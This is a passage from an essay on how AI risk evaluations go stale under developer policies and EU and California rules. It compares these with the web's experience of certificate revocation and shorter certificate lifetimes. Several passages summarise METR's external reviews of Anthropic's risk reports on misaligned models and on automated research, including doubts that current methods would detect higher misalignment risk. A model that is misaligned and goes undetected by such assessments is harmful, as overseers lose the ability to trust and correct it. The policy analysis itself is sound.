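That last condition is a true invalidation trigger, because it concerns whether the old result still fits. But all of OpenAI's triggers start with something OpenAI does, and Google's test for later versions likewise starts with a change Google makes. Both companies try to allow in advance for what outsiders might do. Google, for example, tests with the scaffolds and computing budgets it thinks people are likely to use. If it underestimates these and the model stays the same, the two-part test will not prompt a reassessment. The framework relies on Google's monitoring after release and on evaluations by others to catch the mistake.

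### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report after certain events and also after a set time.

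They must do so when they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has become materially weaker. The code gives five examples:

- A condition has come about that the developer itself had listed as one under which the justification would no longer hold.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, or will, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing per task.
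- People use the model differently, or developers have built it into other systems in a materially different way.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier evaluations, improve the available methods, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

This list is much broader than Google's or OpenAI's, and its last two examples cover events that happen while the model stays the same. A developer must finish the update before releasing a changed model. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time", which the code does not define.

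Developers must update their Model Reports at least every six months, but only for their most capable models on the market, and with three exemptions. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report. It can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe, for each identified risk, as a reference model that has already been fully assessed.

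The first exemption means that a frozen model can go without a six-month update indefinitely. New knowledge about threats can still require an update under the fifth example, but only if the developer learns of it. The project whose scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% published its results, which would have given a developer reasonable grounds for an update. An attacker who built the same scaffold would have kept it secret, and neither the fifth example nor the six-month requirement would then have made the developer of a frozen model update.

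A six-month interval is far too long for a model that changes within weeks, as Claude Mythos Preview did, but the second trigger covers that case.

Industry critics object that reporting every six months is not risk-based. A developer would have to report even if the risk had not changed, and its evaluators would have less time for models whose risk had changed. Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval gives this objection some support.

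The reply is that the exemptions already remove most of the reports written for their own sake. The remaining reports are useful because they come due on a set date, even if nobody notices an event that should have triggered one. The first exemption also takes some work, since a developer cannot honestly claim that a model's capabilities are unchanged without checking. The check may take a few minutes for a frozen model, but for a regularly updated one it could require a good part of the evaluation the developer hoped to avoid.

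The better criticism is probably that the time limit applies to the wrong models. It applies to models that have changed, which triggers already cover, but not to frozen models, whose results go out of date because of events the developer may never hear about. A longer interval without the first exemption would deal with this, though some reports would contain nothing new.

### Certificates under the AI Act

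The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Some are parts of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery, and others are used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring or biometric identification. For some high-risk systems, the developer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to check products.

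Under Article 44, a certificate is valid for the period written on it, up to five years for systems in regulated products and up to four for those on the list of sensitive uses. The developer can ask for an extension up to the same limit, but it depends on a new assessment. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline. A substantial modification of the system also requires a new assessment.

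Of the rules covered here, only those for these certificates combine an expiry date, a power to revoke and a trigger for invalidation. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the sensitive uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

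Certificates that last four or five years cover different things from the capability tests whose findings changed within weeks. The notified body checks matters such as documentation, data quality, human oversight and the developer's quality management, which may change slowly. The requirements also include accuracy and resistance to attack, for which such a long period is harder to defend.

Few AI systems will ever have such a certificate, because developers assess their own systems, without a notified body, for every sensitive use on the list except biometrics. Those systems have no certificate to expire, although a substantial modification still requires a new assessment. General-purpose models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra come under a different part of the Act, so Article 44 does not put an expiry date on any of the evaluation results discussed so far.

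### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

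The rules for results are based on releases. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about. Three months is also the interval that Anthropic abandoned for its own tests in 2024. The law does not limit how old the tests behind a summary may be, so a developer could send a new summary of old evidence.

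| Rule | Regular interval | What requires an earlier review | Does the old result expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a significantly riskier internal model | No |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | None for retesting | A new frontier model, or a later version whose added capability could undermine the case for accepting the risk | No |
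| OpenAI, version of April 2025 | None for retesting | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain, or a change in deployment that the old report does not fit | No fixed date |
| EU code of practice, Measure 7.6 | 6 months for the most capable models, with three exemptions | Reasonable grounds to think the justification is materially weaker | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 44 | Certificate lasts up to 4 or 5 years | Substantial modification, or a finding that the system no longer complies | Yes |
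| California's SB 53 | Framework yearly; summaries on internal use every 3 months or on the developer's own schedule | A new or substantially modified frontier model | No |

### Outside reviews of old claims

These intervals all cover the developer's own work. A relying party who wants an independent opinion has to wait longer, and the result gets older while they wait.

Anthropic's August Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" as of July 15. According to Constantin, Anthropic had previously called the risk very low. METR published its review of the "low" rating on October 20, 67 days after the report and 97 days after July 15. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which the report did not cover.

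In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

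Those reasons make the delay more serious. The risk was low mainly because the models had limited capability, and each new model is designed to be more capable. If the main reason had been good safeguards, the conclusion might have carried over to the next model, provided the safeguards stayed in place. A reader in October could therefore trust METR's view of the July models and still learn little about the models Anthropic was using by then.

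The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's policy asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, which would shorten the delay, but a deeper review is likely to take longer. METR's other review of the August report, on the risk of AI automating research, used extensive non-public data and appeared on November 5, 113 days after the coverage date.

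Delay can sometimes help a reviewer by allowing time for new evidence to emerge. In May 2026, METR reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. This included the results of METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The February conclusion was probably right, but readers had no adequate published argument for it for more than two months.

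In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It still did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

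## Why did revoking web certificates work so badly?

Article 44 of the AI Act lets a notified body withdraw a certificate early, but nobody has much experience of doing this for AI systems yet. Web certificate authorities have revoked millions of certificates, but for most of the web's history the revocation information rarely reached the browsers relying on those certificates.

Revocation worked badly partly because the issuing authority cannot change the copies of a certificate that sit on web servers. The authority keeps a separate record of revocations, so a browser that checks only the certificate cannot detect the revocation.

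Revocation matters most when someone steals a website's private key, the secret number a server uses to prove that a certificate is its own. If revocation fails, the thief can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, which in the early 2010s could be years away.

### Three ways to deliver the news

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list, a signed file of the serial numbers of unexpired certificates that an authority has revoked. Each certificate contains the address of the list that would show its revocation. To check a certificate, a browser downloads the list, verifies the authority's signature, checks that the list is current and then looks for the certificate's serial number.

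A browser can reuse a downloaded list of revoked certificates until the date of the list's next update, so it may miss recent revocations. Geoff Huston's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (APNIC, 2026) examined a list that Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, issued on 22 April 2026. The list was valid until 1 May, so a browser that downloaded it on the first day could, at worst, miss a new revocation for nine days. Let's Encrypt had published a newer version by the following day, and a browser that checked for one would have been much less out of date.

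A browser opening one site needs to know about very few certificates, but Huston's list had 1,562 entries, and some lists are far longer. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the median certificate pointed to a 51-kilobyte list and that the largest list, one of Apple's, was 76 megabytes. Downloading a list at least reveals little about the user, because the same file covers many sites.

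The Online Certificate Status Protocol, or OCSP, lets a browser check whether a single certificate has been revoked. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the authority's server, which returns a short signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The reply may be out of date, because authorities can prepare replies in advance. One that Huston obtained in 2022 was valid for seven days.

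OCSP puts a heavy load on the authority, whose server has to respond while people wait for pages to open. At its peak in 2025, Let's Encrypt handled about 340 billion queries a month, or more than 140,000 a second, according to its *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025). Each query also shows the authority that someone at a particular internet address is visiting a particular site. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but it could have kept some by accident or been legally compelled to collect it.

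With stapling, the website's server fetches the OCSP reply in advance and attaches it to the certificate. The browser no longer contacts the authority, which removes the extra wait and the privacy problem. One reply can serve every visitor until it expires, but it can still be several days old.

Huston points out that an honest server has no reason to keep presenting a certificate it knows has been revoked, while a dishonest one can leave out the stapled reply. Stapling therefore protects visitors against a thief only if their browsers refuse certificates that arrive without one.

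### When no answer comes

All three methods can fail to produce an answer, because the authority's server is down, the network blocks it or the website attaches nothing. The technical standard calls the certificate's status "undetermined" in that case and lets browser makers decide whether the browser should proceed as if the certificate were valid (soft-fail) or refuse to proceed (hard-fail).

Browsers mostly used soft-fail for good practical reasons. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, lists several in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014). Connections to authorities sometimes fail by chance, and hard-fail would turn each failure into a blocked website. Hotel Wi-Fi often has a secure sign-in page but blocks all other traffic until the guest signs in, so the browser could not check the sign-in page's certificate before opening it. Anyone who knocked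 out an authority's server would also take down all the sites that depended on it.

Liu and colleagues still prefer hard-fail when revocation information is missing. They think it would alert users to a real risk and might make customers press unreliable authorities for better service. They also think authorities could spread copies of their lists and replies over many servers, which would make them harder to take offline. But they accept that users would see a hard-failing browser as one that can't load pages other browsers can, and few browser makers would want that reputation.

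Soft-fail has a serious flaw, which is easiest to see by following an attack:

1. A thief copies a bank's private key. The bank notices, and the authority revokes the certificate.
2. The thief sets up a fake Wi-Fi network in a café, and a customer of the bank connects to it.
3. The customer enters the bank's address. The thief's computer responds with the revoked certificate and uses the stolen key to prove that it owns it.
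4. The customer's browser sends an OCSP query to the authority. The query has to travel through the thief's network, and the thief blocks it.
5. The browser gets no reply, soft-fails and opens the fake site.

To use a stolen key, the thief has to intercept traffic between the customer and the bank. A thief who can do that can usually block the status query too, so the check fails when the customer needs it. Langley had made this argument two years earlier, in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), and compared soft-fail checks to a seat belt that works 99% of the time but snaps in a crash.

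The checks also delayed pages, which discouraged sites from using secure connections. Langley reported that a successful OCSP query took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average. Because the checks were slow, reduced privacy and stopped hardly any attacks, Google planned to turn them off in Chrome. By 2014 Chrome had stopped making them by default in most cases.

The argument about speed became weaker as certificate authorities improved their servers. A 2016 study measured a median delay of only 20 milliseconds, though Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) still found a median of 100 milliseconds in Firefox. Faster servers did not weaken the argument about blocking, because it does not depend on speed.

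### Is a check that usually works better than none?

Certificate authorities wanted browsers to resume revocation checks. In March 2017 Kirk Hall, arguing their side on an industry mailing list, said they were happy to accept soft-fail, where the browser accepts a certificate if the check gets no answer. Even if 10% of queries went unanswered, he wrote, showing users a warning in the other 90% would make them much safer. Markham (2017), in *Certificate lifetimes*, replied for Mozilla that an attacker can make the check fail, and quoted Langley's comparison of soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

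Hall's figure rests on the assumption that queries fail at random. If 10% of queries fail by chance, a check will catch 90% of revoked certificates when nobody is interfering, but it will catch none when the thief in the café blocks every query. An average over all connections barely reflects this, because hardly any of them involve an attacker.

The 90% would be worth having against attackers who cannot block the query. Langley went through the possible attackers in 2014, and his analysis gives a fairly clear answer about who is right in each case:

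| Attacker | Can they block the status query? | Does a soft-fail check help? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the victim's Wi-Fi or internet connection | Yes | No |
| A government that controls the cables into a country | Yes | No |
| Sits close to the website's servers, or has redirected its domain name | Often not | Very little |
| Emails the victim a program signed with a stolen key | Usually not | Yes |

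In the third case, the query gets through, but the check still does little good. If the thief saved a "good" reply from before the revocation, they can staple it to the certificate until the reply expires, by which time the website's owner has usually noticed and corrected the redirected domain name. The thief can also get a new certificate instead of using the stolen one. Authorities test whether an applicant controls a domain by sending an email or looking for a particular page on the site, and whoever has taken over the domain can pass that test. If the real owner gets the new certificate revoked, the thief can apply to another authority.

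Hall's argument works well for signed programs. An attacker who only emails the victim a program has no control over the victim's network, so they would need a second, much harder attack to block the check. For websites, Markham's argument is stronger, except perhaps against attackers who neglect to block the check.

Critics of Chrome's decision also defended checking on the grounds that a browser might download a revocation list on a safe network and still have it when an attack came. Langley replied in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that browsers seldom had a list to keep, because they preferred OCSP, which covers only one certificate at a time. Authorities also split their lists to save bandwidth, so the stolen certificate was probably on a part the browser had never downloaded. Langley noted that the critics' argument supported giving browsers a list in advance,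 which Chrome was already trying to do on a small scale.

### What the measurements found

Liu and colleagues studied every stage of revocation, from website owners to browsers. They collected about five million valid certificates from 74 scans of the internet between October 2013 and March 2015. During the last six months of that period, they also downloaded all 2,800 revocation lists for those certificates every day. They then ran up to 244 tests on each of 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

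Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL software that could expose a server's private key, became public in April 2014. Before then, certificate authorities had revoked just over 1% of the unexpired certificates in the study's data. By March 2015, the figure was over 8%.

That was still far too few. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked a certificate had done so a month after the announcement. The study covered the million most popular websites, according to Northeastern University. The other 87% of owners had not revoked their certificates, so even a browser that always checked for revocation could not have warned their visitors.

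None of the mobile browsers that Liu and colleagues tested checked whether certificates had been revoked. On desktop computers, no browser passed every test with its default settings. All except Internet Explorer generally accepted a website's certificate when they could not find out whether it had been revoked. In that situation, Internet Explorer 10 asked the user what to do, and version 11 refused the certificate.

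Liu and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which browsers rarely checked whether certificates had been revoked, so website owners saw little point in revoking them and rarely did, which gave browser makers little reason to check.

### An attempt at hard-fail

Must-staple was an attempt to get rid of soft-fail without making browsers contact the authority. A marker in the certificate requires browsers to refuse the certificate unless the server attaches a current status reply. The authority signs the marker as part of the certificate, so a thief can't remove it. Blocking queries no longer helps the thief in the café, who needs a "good" reply that the authority has stopped issuing. An old reply would work only until it expired, typically within a week.

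Even critics of Chrome's policy agreed that something like must-staple was necessary. GRC, a security website, accepted that soft-fail had let revocation checks be bypassed and expected must-staple to make hard-fail safe and reliable.

For this to work, authorities, browsers and web servers all had to do their part. Chung, Lok and colleagues tested all three in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018). From April to September 2018, they queried 536 of the authorities' status servers every hour from six places around the world. More than a third of the servers had at least one outage, usually lasting a few hours. A two-hour failure at the authority Comodo left about 163,000 popular sites without status replies in some parts of the world.

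Chung and colleagues did not think these outages made hard-fail impractical. A web server can keep a reply for as long as it is valid, which should be enough to get through an outage of a few hours. But the two web servers they tested, Apache and Nginx, did not handle replies properly. Apache threw away a valid reply when it failed to get a new one, and went on sending replies that had expired. Nginx attached no reply for its first visitor, so a browser that obeyed the marker would have refused to open a safe site.

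Firefox was the only browser that obeyed the must-staple marker, though its iPhone version did not. Only 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates had the marker. Chrome's developers declined to support it. One of them explained in *Feature request* that the idea was not fundamentally flawed, but that their measurements showed it wasn't ready. A supporter asked in reply whether those measurements were public.

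Let's Encrypt had issued 97% of the must-staple certificates that Chung and colleagues found. It announced in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that it would reject all requests for new ones from May 2025, which left must-staple with little future.

### Authorities that revoked late

If a certificate is revoked before the website's owner has installed a replacement, visitors whose browsers check for revocation see an error instead of the site. An authority that makes a mistake in issuing certificates may therefore have to choose between breaking the rules by not revoking them and cutting off its own customers.

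The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common standards, requires an authority to revoke a faulty certificate within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. Browser makers can stop trusting an authority that breaks the forum's rules, which would destroy most of its business.

In February 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in its code for checking whether a domain's owner has forbidden Let's Encrypt to issue certificates for that domain. The bug affected about three million certificates, but few posed any danger, because only 445 were for domains whose owners had such a ban in place when Let's Encrypt checked.

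Let's Encrypt asked to be excused from a mass revocation. Mozilla replied that it did not grant exceptions, and that a certificate authority had to decide for itself whether following the rule would do more harm than breaking it. By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 56% of the affected certificates and left more than 1.3 million in place. Owners had already replaced nearly all of the revoked ones.

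According to the authority's incident report, jaas's *Let's Encrypt* (2020), it did not revoke all the remaining certificates at once because that would have left some users less safe. About two-thirds of those certificates were still in use, and Let's Encrypt expected people who saw an error to search for a way round it. The top Google result for Firefox's error message explained how to turn off revocation checks, and few people would have turned them back on. Let's Encrypt kept revoking certificates as their owners replaced them, while others expired. The last ones were gone by 29 May, 12 weeks after the deadline.

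This was a sensible decision about a mostly harmless bug. But Let's Encrypt admitted that the same reasoning would apply to any future case involving millions of certificates, and attackers might have the keys then.

In July 2024, the rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke 83,267 certificates. For about five years, it had left an underscore out of a value it used to check who controlled a domain, and someone might have exploited this to get a certificate for a domain that wasn't theirs.

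DigiCert warned its customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July. The next morning it learned that one of them, Alegeus, had asked a court to stop the revocation. The court issued a temporary order, which arrived at 19:01, about three and a half hours before the deadline. Less than an hour later, DigiCert decided to give all its customers up to five days (Rowley 2024, *DigiCert*).

Alegeus runs a payment platform for healthcare benefits. According to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), it told the court that it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. The post asks why Alegeus signed such contracts when it knew about the 24-hour rule. A reader countered in a comment that Alegeus had plainly authorised its own certificates, so a short delay in revoking them carried little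 risk, while revoking them would certainly have disrupted healthcare systems.

The reader's point is hard to answer for Alegeus alone, but DigiCert had to consider its other customers too. Once it had allowed a delay for one customer, many others said that their circumstances were also exceptional. DigiCert thought most of them probably didn't qualify, but its staff could not review the claims in time, so it delayed almost all the revocations until 3 August. Google's Chrome team had told DigiCert that it had no authority to grant exceptions, but that this delay alone would not be enough reason to punish the company.

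DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand. Some had missed the warning email, and others had thought it was a scam. A member of the Chrome team suggested that authorities could check control of a domain in several ways at once, so that a flaw in one check would not make the certificate invalid. DigiCert liked the idea but noted that it would not help customers replace certificates faster.

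Many certificates stayed in use after DigiCert had revoked them. Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* found 33,201 of the affected certificates on the public web on 30 July. On 6 August, three days after the revocation, 26,373 were still there. So many sites would probably not have kept using revoked certificates if most browsers had been refusing them.

### Lists that arrive before the attack

When Chrome stopped making live checks, Google began sending browsers a list of revoked certificates, called a CRLSet, through Chrome's update system. Hall, then at the certificate authority AffirmTrust, had proposed this with a colleague in 2011. The customer's laptop already has the list when it connects to the café's Wi-Fi, so the thief can't hide the revocation by blocking traffic at that moment. The thief would have to block every update from the time of the revocation onwards.

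The certificates that CRLSets included were added quickly. In 2015 Liu and colleagues found that 60% of them appeared within a day of being revoked and more than 90% within two days. But Google limited the CRLSet file to 250 kilobytes, and it included only 0.35% of all revocations. Of 392 revoked certificates belonging to the thousand most popular websites, only 41 ever appeared in it.

Google designed Chrome's list of revoked certificates mainly for emergencies, such as a break-in at a certificate authority. It also hoped that authorities would label important revocations so that Chrome could leave out routine ones, but they mostly did not. About half of revocations still give no reason, according to Mozilla, and some certificate owners probably don't disclose security problems. Mozilla concludes that a list is safe only if it includes every revocation.

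In 2014 Langley estimated that a complete list of revoked certificates would take up 39 megabytes, and perhaps 300 within five years. He doubted that this was a good use of people's bandwidth when the same resources could go to other kinds of protection.

Mozilla solved the size problem with CRLite, which collects the certificates recorded in public logs, checks which ones authorities have revoked and encodes the results in two compact filters. The first flags every revoked certificate in the set, along with some valid ones, and the second separates the revoked from the valid. Firefox users download about 300 kilobytes a day on average, while the original lists total 300 megabytes. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and checks certificates on the user's own computer, so the check doesn't reveal to anyone else which sites the user visits.

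Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users with Firefox 137 in 2025 and later extended it to Android, according to a Mozilla release note. As CRLite took over 80% of revocation checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds. *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (Ristić, 2025) suggests that Let's Encrypt's plan to abandon OCSP may have prompted Mozilla to finish the work.

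Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. By then, the CA/Browser Forum had made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory, as heise online's *Schedule published* explains. Google's certificate authority postponed ending its OCSP service until May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025). The web has gone back to revocation lists, its oldest method, except that browser makers now download the lists and pass on what their users need.

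Browser makers vary greatly in how many revocations they pass on to their browsers. According to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser generally makes no live checks, and its revocation lists, called CRLSets, include only a subset of revocations. Mozilla counted about 35,000 entries in Chrome's list, out of four million revocations. Huston found only 1,081, but the tool he used, which Langley had recommended in 2012, may not read current lists properly. On either count, Chrome's list leaves out about 99% of revocations or more.

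Huston also tested this directly in April 2026. He obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoked it less than four hours later and confirmed that it was on the authority's revocation list. After 48 hours he opened the site in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, and none of them gave a warning. This was expected of Chrome, but it conflicts with Mozilla's statement that Firefox receives all revocations in updates every 12 hours. Such a new certificate may have been a hard case for a system that relies on public logs, and one test cannot show how often Firefox misses a revocation. But it shows that even a user with the most complete list available may get no warning two days after a revocation.

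## Why did the web turn to shorter certificate lifetimes?

A browser can check a certificate's expiry date even if it never receives a revocation notice. The date is in the certificate itself, so the thief in the café has no message to block. The thief can use the bank's stolen certificate only until it expires, which limits the theft to three days instead of 300 if the certificate has three days left.

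In 2011, Adam Langley proposed certificates that last only a few days. Geoff Huston quotes the proposal in his article for APNIC. A website's server would replace its certificate automatically while keeping the same key, and an authority that wanted to revoke a certificate would stop renewing it. Browsers would not have to look up whether a certificate had been revoked, and an authority could go offline for six hours without causing trouble.

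### Who decides how recent is recent enough?

The idea is older than Langley's post. In 1998 the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* that whoever accepts a certificate should decide how recent the evidence must be, because that person bears the risk of being wrong. In his example, an electronic badge checker at the door of a sensitive room might need proof of employment no more than a day old. A weekly revocation list can't provide that. The simplest recent evidence is a newly issued certificate, which an employee fired yesterday couldn't get.

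An ordinary certificate is good until its expiry date unless it is revoked, so a careful person always has to check whether it has been. Rivest proposed a certificate with three dates. It would be definitely good from the first date to the second and probably good from the second to the third, and nobody should accept it after that. During the "probable" period, someone with little at stake could rely on the certificate, and someone with more to lose could ask for a new one.

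Rivest's proposal to abolish revocation lists still needed a way to handle stolen keys. He dealt with these separately, since an employee whose key is stolen still works for the company. A network of bureaus would collect reports of lost keys and issue "certificates of health" stating that no such report had arrived for a particular key.

McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, replied that some of Rivest's objections came from assumptions about where people would use revocation lists. They found that lists were the most efficient method in some of the three settings they examined. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, give the example of a company's internal server that checks thousands of employees. The server can download one list and use it for all of them, which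 is more efficient than making every employee fetch new proof. Web browsers are in the opposite position, since each needs to know about only a few certificates.

The two sides also disagreed about who bears the risk. According to Li and Feigenbaum, McDaniel and Rubin thought an online shop had more to lose than its customers, whose liability for credit card fraud is limited. Li and Feigenbaum mostly agreed with Rivest. They thought the main risk fell on the person who accepts the certificate, or on that person's insurer, and noted that only the person accepting it can refuse old evidence at the time. An insurer can still enforce an age limit afterwards by asking for proof that the policyholder followed it.

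Under their rule, a person should accept a certificate only if it has not expired and *f* ≥ *u* − *d*, where *u* is the time of use, *f* is the last time the issuer confirmed the certificate's contents, and *d* is the maximum age of confirmation the person will tolerate. If *d* is one day, a confirmation from this morning passes and one from last week fails. A new certificate moves *f* forward, and so does a recent statement that the old certificate is still good. Short lifetimes and revocation checks therefore both provide recent confirmation, but a thief can block revocation checks.

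In *Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (2012), Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues built a prototype that used certificates lasting four days, about as long as browsers kept an OCSP reply. The website's server checked for a new certificate every day, so if an attempt failed, the owner had a few days to fix the problem. The prototype worked with existing browsers because they already warned users about expired certificates. The protection was imperfect, since some users click through such warnings.

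### Two votes

The CA/Browser Forum's first rules allowed certificates to last 60 months, later cut to 39. By 2019 the limit was 825 days, and Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed reducing it to about a year. All seven browser makers and other software companies that voted supported the proposal, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2*. Eleven certificate authorities voted yes, 20 voted no and two abstained. The proposal needed two-thirds of the authorities' votes, so it failed.

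The browser makers did not need the authorities' agreement, however, because a browser can refuse any certificate. Apple announced in early 2020 that its software would reject certificates issued from that September onward if they lasted more than 398 days, and Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit. This was close to what Rivest had recommended, except that the browser makers set a single limit for all their users and every site they visited.

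Clint Wilson of Apple made the next proposal, which the forum adopted in April 2025. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 authorities voted yes, none voted no and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted supported it. So did at least six authorities that had opposed the 2019 proposal, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign. Helme, who runs training courses on web certificates, credits the sponsors' willingness to adapt the proposal after industry feedback. The authorities had also seen in 2020 that voting no did not stop lifetimes from getting shorter.

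The maximum lifetime of a new certificate was 398 days until March 15, 2026, when it fell to 200. It falls to 100 days on March 15, 2027 and to 47 days on March 15, 2029. The sponsors spread the change over four years partly so that the forum could alter the schedule if unexpected problems came up.

### The reasons behind the 47-day limit

The ballot's first reason is that a certificate describes the facts on the day it was issued, so it becomes less reliable with time. For example, someone may sell a domain name while still holding a valid certificate for it. Revocation helps only if somebody notices the sale and tells the certificate authority, but an expiry date limits how long the seller holds a valid certificate even if nobody notices.

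The sponsors also argue that revocation depends on too many people doing their part, but the ballot calls validity periods and browsers' enforcement of them "incredibly reliable". Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage when an authority issues certificates wrongly, and let the web abandon a weak encryption method sooner.

Short lifetimes make changes easier, as Let's Encrypt's closure of its OCSP service shows. Let's Encrypt stopped putting the service's address in new certificates, then waited more than 90 days before switching the service off. By then, every certificate containing the address had expired. With five-year certificates, the same approach would have taken five years.

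The ballot lists automation only as a side benefit of short lifetimes, though it is often given as their main purpose. The forum's 24-hour revocation rule already depended on owners being able to replace a certificate within a day, which many of DigiCert's customers could not do in 2024. An owner whose software renews a certificate every month or so has a tested way to replace it in an emergency, so short lifetimes should also make revocation less disruptive. Once automated, renewing a certificate takes little work, unlike renewing an AI evaluation.

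### The certificate and the evidence behind it

After checking that an applicant controls a domain, a certificate authority may reuse the result for later certificates, so a certificate issued today can rest on a check from last year. Shortening the certificate's lifetime does not limit this reuse.

The forum therefore limits two periods, one for the certificate and one for the reuse of the domain check. At worst, an authority issues a certificate on the last day it may reuse the check, and a browser accepts that certificate on its last valid day. The evidence is then as old as both periods added together:

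| Rules | Certificate lifetime | Reuse of domain check | Oldest possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 825 days | 825 days | 1,650 days, or about four and a half years |
| Before March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| If the forum had shortened only the certificate | 47 days | 398 days | 445 days |
| From March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The third row shows why the second limit matters. If certificates lasted 47 days but the old reuse period still applied, a website could renew about eight times on a single check. Each new certificate would look fresh, even though the person who passed the check might have lost the domain months earlier.

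The ballot sets a looser limit on reusing other evidence, such as checks on a company's legal identity, cutting the maximum from 825 days to 398. A 47-day certificate may therefore carry a company name that nobody has checked for over a year. This is defensible if companies change their names less often than domains change hands, though the ballot gives no figures for either.

HARICA, a Greek certificate authority, opposed the ten-day limit when Wilson (2025) put the proposal to the forum in *Discussion Period Begins*. It saw no significant gain in security and pointed out that an owner who has already passed the domain check can replace a revoked certificate faster. Losing that speed would matter in an emergency, at least for owners who do the check by hand.

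A new method could make repeated checks require almost no work from domain owners. Today an owner's software usually has to prove control for each check by changing something on the website or in the domain's records. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* describes how the owner could instead add one permanent entry to those records, which the authority would look for at each renewal. Each check would still provide new evidence, because whoever takes over the domain can delete the entry, but a new owner who leaves old entries in place would get less protection.

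### What Let's Encrypt is changing

Let's Encrypt has issued 90-day certificates since 2015, when one or two years was typical. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that 90 days was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. Automatic renewal was less common then, and getting every site to use encryption mattered more than getting every owner to automate.

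In July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days. Any owner can choose a six-day certificate instead, and 45-day certificates have been an option since May 2026.

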